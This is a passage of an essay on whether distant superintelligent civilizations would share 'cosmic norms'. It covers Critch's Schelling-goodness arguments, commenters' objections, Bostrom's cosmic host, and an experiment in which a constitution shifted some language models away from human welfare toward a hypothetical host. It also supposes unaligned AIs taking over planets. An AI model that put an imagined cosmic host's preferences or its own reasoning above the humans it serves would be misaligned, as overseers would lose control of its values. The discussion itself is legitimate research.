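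It is hard to say how many advanced civilizations would have far-reaching goals. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have argued that expansion tends to happen even when most of a society opposes it, because a small group can launch its own ships once doing so takes few resources. But a civilization could want more territory without caring about places it will never reach. Other proposals describe civilizations that stay quiet. In one, they shut down most activity for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computation is more efficient. In another, by the futurist John Smart, they develop ever smaller and denser technology and avoid contact to preserve the diversity of other civilizations. Such a civilization could still care what happens elsewhere, but it might mainly want civilizations to leave each other alone.

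If agents with local goals are common, cosmic norms could still exist among other agents. The norms would influence a local maximizer only through someone who could affect its galaxy. For example, a neighbor that cooperates with distant civilizations might make an ordinary trade, offering the maximizer paperclips for respecting their norms.

### Similar estimates of who else exists

The third assumption is mostly about belief. More intelligent agents draw better conclusions from evidence, so they should tend to agree about the facts when they have the same evidence. But civilizations that never interact have different evidence, and each can be certain only that it is itself a superintelligence, not that any others exist.

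In the example with many maximizers and pi calculators, suppose nobody knows how common each kind is. When the losses, gains and correlations are the same on both sides, each agent has reason to cooperate if it thinks the other kind is more than half as common as its own. If both think the two kinds are equally common, both cooperate. But if each takes its own existence as a sign that its kind is typical, and concludes that the other kind is only 40% as common, neither cooperates, although neither has made an obvious mistake.

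Agreement about how common each kind of agent is doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If both knew that pi calculators were three times as common as maximizers, the pi calculators would expect to lose more from each other's concessions than they gained from the maximizers', so they would refuse to trade at this rate. They might accept another rate, but the two kinds of agent would have to settle on it without talking.

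Errors can also waste resources without stopping cooperation. A maximizer that greatly overestimates how many pi calculators exist might fill its region with computers calculating digits that hardly anyone wants. If many agents make different errors like this, each may follow norms that suit an imaginary cosmic host.

How much weight a superintelligence gives other agents depends partly on its goals. Bostrom notes that the many-worlds interpretation may have practical consequences for agents whose values are tied to their own branch, but no immediate ones for agents that take a purely impersonal view. Two superintelligences could therefore agree completely about physics and still give other civilizations different weights. The orthogonality thesis matters to this part of the estimate because it allows either kind of goal.

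Agents must also estimate how similar their reasoning is, and language models are poor at this so far. When Kundu and colleagues let models read each other's explanations and judge their similarity themselves, the models consistently rated themselves as highly similar. Gemini and Claude also responded to random similarity scores. A superintelligence would presumably be harder to fool, but it would have no explanations from distant agents to read.

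### One way of dividing the gains

Two agents could be perfectly rational, agree on all the facts, know each other's goals, and still not know how to divide the gains from cooperation. Each would need to know what the other expects. The orthogonality thesis does not bear directly on this, though an agent will usually prefer a rule that favors its own goal. The rules Bostrom considers include one vote per person, one per computing operation, and extra votes for civilizations with certain kinds of preferences.

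Suppose civilization A controls 90 units of resources and civilization B controls 10. Each unit is worth one point to its owner if spent on the owner's goal, or three points to the other civilization if spent on the other's goal. Each civilization divides its resources between the two goals in proportion to the votes it thinks each side has. A has 90% of the votes if they are proportional to resources, but only half if every civilization gets one vote.

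| Rule | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Each spends only on its own goal | 90 | 10 |
| Both allot votes by resources | 108 | 28 |
| Both give each civilization one vote | 60 | 140 |
| A allots votes by resources, B gives each civilization one vote | 96 | 32 |

Agent A does worse under equal votes than alone, so it has no self-interested reason to accept them. It might accept them for moral reasons, but an argument from self-interest can't rely on those. A norm that rests only on incentives will therefore tend to protect whoever already controls more, at least when the parties know their own positions.

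The last row is more encouraging. Each civilization follows the rule that favors itself, and both still do better than they would alone. So members of a cosmic host might not need a single rule, as long as their rules are similar enough. This works only if each is willing to help a civilization that uses a different rule. If each helps only those that accept its own rule, they end up with 90 and 10, and they would need a focal point to do better.

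### Giving different models the same premises

If advanced agents tend to draw the same conclusions from the same premises, differences between them may matter less. A researcher tested something like this in 2026 by giving language models a constitution that took the cosmic host seriously. The researcher started with 37 principles based on an early constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. Six AI delegates with different ethical outlooks proposed changes to every principle, and another model combined their proposals into two documents. One expressed 10% credence in the existence of a cosmic host and its norms, and the other 90%.

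The models then faced 30 moral scenarios, which language models had written using ideas from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In each, a model chose whether to favor human welfare, reduce suffering or follow the preferences of the cosmic host. Most models went through the scenarios three times under each condition. The researcher separately tested whether the 90% document changed the models' answers to the Newcomb-like questions.

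| Model | Tendency without a constitution | Change in choices for the host with the 90% document | Change in evidential answers with the 90% document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Strong focus on reducing suffering | Decrease | +6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong focus on human welfare | +4 points | +12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Chose the host's option 18% of the time | +17 points | +29 points |

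After reading the document, Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 percentage points less often, mostly choosing to reduce suffering instead. The document gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering and also recommended cooperation with other civilizations, and models could follow one part more than the other. In one scenario, the host's option would let trillions of simulated beings go on suffering, and several models stopped choosing it after reading the 90% document.

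Gemini 3 Pro was the only one of the three models that moved far toward the host, and with the 10% document it moved 15 points away. To find out what caused these shifts, the researcher wrote another document that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare and mainly told the model to choose policies it could endorse for similar agents everywhere. Gemini's choices for the host rose by 25 points, more than with the explicitly cosmic document. The reasoning about policies may have influenced Gemini more than the idea of a cosmic host. But the new document also left out the absolute priority on suffering, which could explain part of the increase. For the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choices for the host rose by 26 points with this document but only 12 with the 90% one.

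The samples are too small to support fine comparisons. Thirty scenarios repeated three times give 90 answers, so Opus 4.5's 4-point shift is three or four answers and could easily be chance. Gemini's 17-point shift is about 15 answers, which is harder to attribute to chance, but a model's three answers to the same scenario are not independent. Gemini may also have misread its instructions at times. In a related discussion with two other models, it kept describing the 10% document as expressing much higher credence, even after they quoted the text.

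All of these models learned from human writing, and developers train some models on the output of others. If they had all chosen the host's option, their agreement might have reflected only similar training data. Their disagreement is somewhat more informative, because the same document moved them in different directions even though they have far more in common than superintelligences from separate planets would. Developers' training choices may explain much of that difference. A superintelligence might be able to reason its way past habits acquired in training, but it might also keep them, and civilizations elsewhere would have trained their AIs in ways nobody here can predict.

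## Whether shared norms would be recognized, obeyed and moral

Agents that reason alike and care about distant regions still can't follow the same norms unless each can work out on its own what they are. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch argues that civilizations can find common norms by reasoning, and that many would look familiar to humans. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), he proposes a way to guess what these norms are.

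### Norms found by reasoning

Critch thinks the usual story about acausal trade is misleading. In that story, two civilizations simulate each other and then exchange favors. For example, one makes beautiful paperclips, and in return the other gives some animals happy lives. Arguments or proofs about each other would take much less computation than nested simulations. A civilization would also do better to produce something many others value than to look for a single partner with unusual tastes. Civilizations could also agree on rules, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. They would then resemble a society more than a market, and each would have some say in what the society tolerates.

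Critch thinks moral philosophy has long been, very approximately, a search for the norms of such a society. For example, a philosopher who asks whether people should keep promises is partly asking what rule other reflective beings would support, given that they are reflecting on it too.

Critch's main candidate for a common norm is respect for boundaries. A boundary is anything that roughly separates what happens inside from what happens outside, such as a cell membrane, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch thinks "Copy each season's fashions" seems less important than "Get my consent before entering my home" because only the second is about respecting a boundary. At the largest scale, aliens would need some form of consent before visiting Earth. A civilization that could never come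 here would also need consent to fill our region with copies of itself, presumably by getting someone here to build them.

Any being that lasts has a boundary to protect, so many civilizations would plausibly think of a norm of respecting boundaries. But a commenter finds the idea far from clear and points out that Critch has offered little mathematics for it. The norm also doesn't determine where the boundaries are. A paperclip maximizer that had conquered Earth might sincerely respect boundaries while regarding the whole planet as within its own.

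Critch does not expect these norms to make AI safe. He strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them, since even humans, who know many of them, treat each other badly. An AI might also take over before it had thought about them. Critch suggests that the norms probably allow newcomers time to learn them, because nobody wants to live under rules that are impossible to discover soon enough. But that extra time would not help the people an AI harmed in the meantime.

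He leaves open whether agents would hold these norms as final or instrumental goals, and expects that some agents would hold any popular norm as a final goal and others as an instrumental one. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, since a saint and a paperclip maximizer could both keep their promises.

### Meeting in Paris

The later essay relies on focal points, also called Schelling points after the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people agree to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but phones and the internet fail across the city before they choose a place or an hour. Critch expects most readers to pick the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each person goes there because the other probably will too, even if neither likes the tower.

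If one of them had merely lost a phone, both would be less confident, because the other person might have sent directions and assumed they were received. The blackout helps because it gives them common knowledge that both are guessing. Each knows this, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Now suppose ten strangers join them, and everyone tries to go where most of the others will go. Critch thinks each person can now be more confident, partly for statistical reasons. If 60% of a population favors one of two answers, most members of a random group of 11 will favor it about 75% of the time. In a group of 101, the figure is about 98%. Another reason is what he calls the Schelling participation effect. Crossing Paris takes effort, so people who are unsure may stay at their hotels. In a larger group the likely meeting place is clearer, so more people set out, which makes the trip worthwhile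 for others who were hesitant.

The wish to agree can also turn a small majority into a large one. If 60% of people favor one of two answers and everyone reports their own view, two people chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. If everyone instead tries to give the most common answer, and all know which one that is, they will always agree.

However, people have to know who else is playing. A commenter who has lived in Paris most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the official starting point for measuring French roads. The commenter then asked Google's Gemini, which chose the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and the square when asked in French. Adding more strangers does not help someone who is wrong about what kind of strangers they are, and humans know very little about other civilizations.

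### The argument that stealing is bad

Critch applies the same reasoning to moral questions with two possible answers, such as "Is stealing good or bad?" He imagines putting the question separately to beings from every plausible kind of civilization, all of whom know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. The answer most of them would give is the "cosmic Schelling answer". The claim that this answer is "bad" is a prediction about what real beings would say in an imaginary game. It doesn't imply that stealing is bad, or that every alien thinks it is.

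"Bad" here means only that stealing counts against a plan, and other considerations may outweigh it. Critch defines stealing roughly as crossing the resource boundaries of something capable of mutual coordination, without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Predators that everyone expects to go on hunting are not stealing in this sense. His argument then has five steps:

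1. It is easy to see why a civilization would have some norm against stealing. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay under its control.
2. It is hard to see how a civilization could flourish if its main norm were that stealing is good. Its members would spend so much on guarding their resources that they would struggle to do anything complicated together.
3. Intelligent beings would notice this difference, because the case for "bad" is short and general, while the case for "good" needs special assumptions.
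4. Each would expect the others to notice it too, so "bad" is the obvious choice for anyone trying to match them.
5. "Bad" is therefore the most common answer.

Critch adds that a norm against stealing can help at every scale, among people in a village, villages in a country, and perhaps civilizations in some larger union. Norms that help groups of every size survive and grow will tend to have more beings living under them, and so more to support them in the game. He argues similarly that mutually beneficial trade is Schelling-good. He finds it harder to predict answers that depend on human biology, such as whether it is wrong to punish gay relationships, though he guesses that it is.

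One objection is that the definition of stealing already contains the conclusion. Critch largely accepts this, since the basic argument has to be simple for other minds to find it, and he is more interested in how agreement builds on it. But this also means his method works best for norms that settle very little. Nearly everyone can agree that taking someone's resources without permission counts against a plan, but people who fight over land usually disagree about whose land it is.

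Simple arguments can also give the wrong answer. In one of Critch's examples, 10% of beings say "good" for a simple reason, 20% say "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% say "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who can follow only the simple reasons will see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", although 80% favor "good". Humans could easily make this mistake. A superintelligence would be less likely to, which gives some support to Bostrom's view that it would be better than humans at working out cosmic norms.

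### Whether other civilizations would ask the same question

Wei Dai doubts that the question about stealing would occur to everyone. People who use AI agents to write code routinely shut them down and take back their computing power, and the agents do the same to their own agents. A whole civilization might work like this, with countless agents serving one central superintelligence. It might think stealing is good because asking permission wastes time, or it might never treat stealing as a moral issue. On this view, stealing matters to humans because their values differ, and because a thief can't create loyal agents to make full use of what they steal.

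Critch asked in reply how often the programmer intervenes. If the programmer intervenes after more than half of the words the agent produces, the agent hardly counts as separate from the programmer, so there is no theft. If interventions are rare, the programmer usually leaves the agent's resources alone, and Critch wants to know why. He also denied choosing stealing because humans care about it. While working on a mathematical description of agents, he had noticed that agents persist where others tend to respect their boundaries, and "stealing" was the nearest English word for failing to respect them. Finally, he pointed out that he assumes everyone is trying to answer the same question only in the imaginary game, and does not claim this about real civilizations.

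This last reply preserves the claim that the question has an answer, but it makes the answer matter less in practice. If most civilizations never ask about stealing, what they would say in the game may have little effect on what they do. Wei Dai's example could also describe a paperclip maximizer, which might consist of millions of obedient copies by the time it met anyone else. It could work out why other civilizations have a norm against stealing, but it would have had no need for one among its own copies.

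Other civilizations might judge theft from insiders and theft from outsiders separately. Some human groups have forbidden theft among themselves while approving of raids on outsiders. A commenter suggested that such a civilization would find "stealing" an unnatural category and would expect more agreement that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch answered that groups belong to larger groups, so a raid is theft at the next scale up and damages the larger group in the same way. He allowed that if people had to say which kind of theft was better, they might well choose theft from outsiders.

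His answer is more persuasive for neighbors than for civilizations that never meet. Two tribes in one valley can ruin each other with raids, and tribes that make peace may outgrow those that don't. Civilizations that never meet can't raid each other, and nothing similar rewards them for treating each other well. Another commenter asked why it would be bad to steal from a civilization with no causal connection to one's own. Critch thinks people will eventually adopt a broader notion of causation under which such theft is not a special case. That notion may be correct, but this wouldn't show that civilizations that adopt it survive more often.

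The commenter suggested that civilizations might generalize from norms they learned through contact. Humans often do something like this, as when they keep promises to the dead. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to generalize this way if it checks what it gains from following each rule.

### Recognizing, endorsing and adhering

Critch distinguishes between recognizing a norm, endorsing it and adhering to it. Recognizing a norm means knowing that it is the Schelling answer, endorsing it means telling others that it is good, and adhering to it means following it at least to some degree. Critch grew up around communities where everyone knew that the expected answer was that premarital sex was bad. They would confidently have given that answer in a survey that asked them to match their neighbors, but most of them were having premarital sex. At the cosmic scale, Critch imagines a norm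 that 1% of beings follow and the rest have no view about. It could still be the Schelling answer if it were easier to defend than its opposite.

Moral realists also have to explain how knowing leads to acting. According to the moral-truth argument, a superintelligence that recognized moral truths would be motivated by them, which internalists accept more readily than externalists do. Knowing a Schelling answer is less motivating, because it is only knowing what others would say. For example, an atheist can know what a church teaches about Sunday worship without wanting to attend. Critch agrees that the is-ought distinction remains and that people can know such norms and fail to act on them.

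An incentive can change how an agent acts without changing what it values. Critch argues that almost any agent with goals can benefit from cooperation. By following simple, widely acceptable norms, an agent makes it easier for others to identify it as a good partner and avoids permanent hostility. Other civilizations might also see Earth as a promising partner instead of a threat to contain. A paperclip maximizer could accept all these reasons while still valuing only paperclips.

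But the benefits of following a norm depend on whether other agents follow it, and a Schelling answer only concerns what they would say. If only 1% of beings follow a norm, a maximizer that obeys it may never gain anything. To benefit, it needs its own cooperation to make a distant AI's cooperation sufficiently more likely, and the fact that both would call stealing bad is little evidence that it does.

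A focal point is more useful when agents already have an incentive to cooperate and only need to choose a rule. Drivers who want to avoid a crash benefit from knowing which side of the road everyone will use. Distant civilizations have a similar problem when they divide the gains from cooperation. But "trade is good" doesn't determine the price, and Critch's simple arguments give no reason to prefer one vote per civilization over votes in proportion to resources.

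### Habryka's question

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, asked why he would want to act on cosmic Schelling answers. He would rather follow his own considered morality, which sometimes favors obvious focal points and sometimes doesn't. He also suspected that if beings across the cosmos had to say whether to follow their own moral sense or the cosmic Schelling answer, most would choose their own moral sense because the argument for it is simpler.

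Critch found this reasonable. In his view, someone who thinks about the future of large parts of the universe should consider which norms other civilizations could recognize. He argued that paying some attention to norms that work at every scale would reduce the risk of wars between human groups that use AI, destructive conflict between humans and AIs, and a decision by simulators to shut our world down. But he does not want people to obey these norms in every case, and he would not argue strongly that they should outweigh people's other concerns.

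This modest position is easier to defend, but it may not restrain a superintelligence. A paperclip maximizer could consider the norm as Critch asks, counting the theft of a planet as a disadvantage, and still take the planet because it valued the resulting paperclips more.

### Whose norms they would be

Civilizations could also obey a norm that has little to do with morality. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* suspects that human moral philosophy reflects the peculiarities of humans and of life on Earth. Other civilizations' norms could depend on facts about the cosmos that humans don't know. If most civilizations hated logarithmic spirals, for example, there would be a norm against them, and humans would be breaking it without knowing.

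An agent could have excellent prudential reasons not to draw spirals. Few people would conclude that drawing them is wrong in itself, though it might be rude to do so in front of someone who hates them. Critch's method would probably miss a norm against drawing spirals, because most minds would not find a short argument for it. So the norms that are easiest to guess may not be the ones that powerful civilizations enforce.

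Wei Dai raised a more serious possibility in response to the 2023 essay. If humans are likely to lose control of AI, and human civilization is typical, many or most members of the acausal economy may be unaligned AIs that other civilizations created by accident. Wei Dai also asked why these members would have norms instead of combining their goals into a single utility function. Critch replied that combining goals is risky because a partner could exaggerate its preferences beforehand to get a larger share. Agents would first need rules about whether and how to combine. He therefore thinks boundaries are more basic than any shared goal.

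If he is right, even unaligned AIs would have some norms that humans recognize. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer, for example, would each want the other to stay out of its territory. But they might have a strict rule against stealing from each other and no rule about how to treat the creatures already living there when they arrived.

The answer also depends on how much weight each member gets. Critch's argument gives more weight to civilizations with larger populations. A commenter objected that if weight depends on resources instead, Critch may be underestimating single AIs that have consumed their home planets. To rely less on any one person's guess, Critch suggests starting with a broad population, asking each member what population it would consider, and averaging their answers. This process can be repeated.

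Another commenter worried that this averaging would favor agents that consider only themselves. Suppose such agents make up 1% of the starting population, and everyone else estimates their share correctly. Averaging raises the share to 1.99%, because the self-absorbed agents give all their weight to themselves and also receive 1% of everyone else's. If the others' estimates stay at 1%, the share passes half after about 70 rounds. Critch replied that civilizations do better when their members take account of one another. That may keep the starting share small, but in this example a starting share of 1% still grows to a majority.

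Inequality among members affects the moral reasons to obey more than the prudential ones. *what can we say about the cosmic host* notes that if a few dominant civilizations impose the rules by coercion, people have more prudential reason to comply and less moral reason. The post adds that the host's preferences have a weaker claim to bind anyone if its members are a small part of all advanced civilizations. For example, a civilization that shut itself down to wait for a cooler universe might wake to rules it had no part in making.

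Critch is more hopeful about aggression. He accepts that violent civilizations may exist and that invasions probably happen, but he thinks threatening a civilization with death unless it gives up its values would be Schelling-bad, for the same reasons that stealing and killing are. He also expects the norms to include limits on their enforcement, leaving civilizations some freedom to develop their own ideas of what is good.

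### Beings with no power

A commenter on Critch's later essay tested this hope by asking a question of the same form: is it good or bad to exclude from moral concern, and exploit without limit, sentient beings that have no effective power? The commenter predicted that the cosmic Schelling answer would be "good".

Critch disagreed, though he was less confident than he was about stealing. He thinks sentient beings would generally want a kind of cosmic insurance against merciless exploitation, because they might become powerless in the future. He thinks they would also expect most others to want it, and so would answer "bad".

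The value of a norm of mercy as insurance depends on how likely a civilization is to become powerless. Suppose a civilization would lose 100 points if others exploited it, and could gain 5 points by exploiting others while it was strong. If it has a 10% chance of becoming powerless, a reliable norm saves it 10 points on average and makes it forgo 4.5, so it should want the norm. If the chance is only 1%, the norm saves it 1 point and makes it forgo 4.95. The argument is therefore weakest for civilizations whose power is already secure, and these probably have the most influence over cosmic norms.

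Even a civilization that wants a norm against exploiting the weak may not follow it. Exploiting a weak neighbor would not make the civilization itself less protected later, unless others find out or its choice is evidence of how they will choose. Critch's argument also starts from what sentient beings want. A paperclip maximizer that feels nothing might want a norm that protects its factories, but it would have no particular reason to want the norm to cover suffering.

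The commenter replied that no powerful beings have come to make humans behave better, so many sentient creatures seem to have no one to defend them. If civilizations don't follow the norm, presumably nobody strong enough is willing to enforce it. Critch answered that Earth may be under observation, in either a simulation or what he calls a vivarium, an artificial world that contains life but need not be a copy of anything. The observers might judge how dangerous humans are by how they treat other sentient life. Even without observers, humanity's descendants may one day meet aliens who judge them the same way. He also repeated that a norm can be the Schelling answer even when nobody enforces it.

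The commenter disagreed, arguing that observers who could prevent suffering and chose not to would bear more responsibility for it than humans do, and that the first aliens to reach us would probably be more interested in expansion than in kindness. This is a stronger argument about obedience than Critch's reply, because even a universally recognized norm protects no one if nobody acts on it. But the lack of rescuers on Earth is weak evidence about civilizations that are too far away to come.

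Another question is which beings the norms would cover. Critch's definition of stealing protects only things capable of mutual coordination. One commenter finds it plausible that norms would arise between parties whose power differs by a few orders of magnitude, but would need a better reason to believe they would extend to grass. Critch agrees that grass matters much less than humans do, but warns against treating a small value as zero. To a superintelligence, humans might be closer to grass than to a partner in coordination. Another commenter notes that people take what they like from oysters, and asks why a coalition of advanced minds would see humans any differently.

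The commenter who imagined the norm against spirals also raises the possibility that humans are not advanced enough to count, or that their treatment of animals has already marked them as defectors whom others may exploit. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* suggests a more generous rule, under which anyone who honestly tries to work out the norms and follow them counts as a cooperator. Humans could qualify by trying, but infants and most animals could not, so they would still depend on someone else's concern.

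Bostrom points out that powerful agents who care about the weak can shape the norms and also use their own resources to do more than the norms require. Norms can also come to protect beings who took no part in making them. A small group might adopt "help anyone in need" because it benefits every member, then later meet huge numbers of strangers who need help and apply the norm to them too. Bostrom hopes that modest concern would be enough to remedy the situation of all lesser beings.

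These routes make protection for the weak more likely, but only if some powerful agents care about the weak for their own sake or keep following a norm after it has stopped benefiting them. A group of strict maximizers would do neither, and would try to change a norm like "help anyone in need" once they noticed it had become a burden. So this part of the hope for friendly cosmic norms depends on at least some advanced agents having good values.

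### Making the norms moral by definition

One could settle whether cosmic norms are moral by defining morality to include them, as in Bostrom's constitutive reasons. Critch instead says that "Schelling-good" does not mean "good", so he can admit that the most common answer might be wrong. He still thinks his theory may amount to a limited form of moral realism. The Schelling answer is the same whichever member of the population one asks, but it would not exist without minds to give it.

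If cosmic norms are part of morality by definition, nobody has to explain why it is wrong to break them. But the definition also applies to norms most people would find terrible. If the host agrees that its members may do as they like with weaker beings, doing so is morally permitted. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to judge the host's norms by some other standard, and that standard then determines what is moral.

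Bostrom could resist the conclusion in several ways. He suggests that "wrong" may refer permanently to what our own norms condemn, in which case the host's norms would be moral only so far as they matched ours. He also suggests that a rule that does nothing to help agents live together may not be a moral norm at all. That might exclude the ban on spirals, but not clearly a treaty by which superintelligences divided the universe peacefully among themselves and ignored everyone else.

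A third way is to count only the norms that the host would accept after much reflection. This could make the norms more humane, but it may also weaken the incentive to obey them. A paperclip maximizer has a prudential reason to care about what other agents will actually reward and punish, but not about what they would want if they were wiser, unless they will become wiser or, as Bostrom thinks possible, already have. Even then, their norms would protect the weak only if reflection leads powerful minds to care about the weak, or if protecting the weak happens to benefit the powerful. The first possibility is close to the old claim that sufficiently intelligent agents converge on morality.
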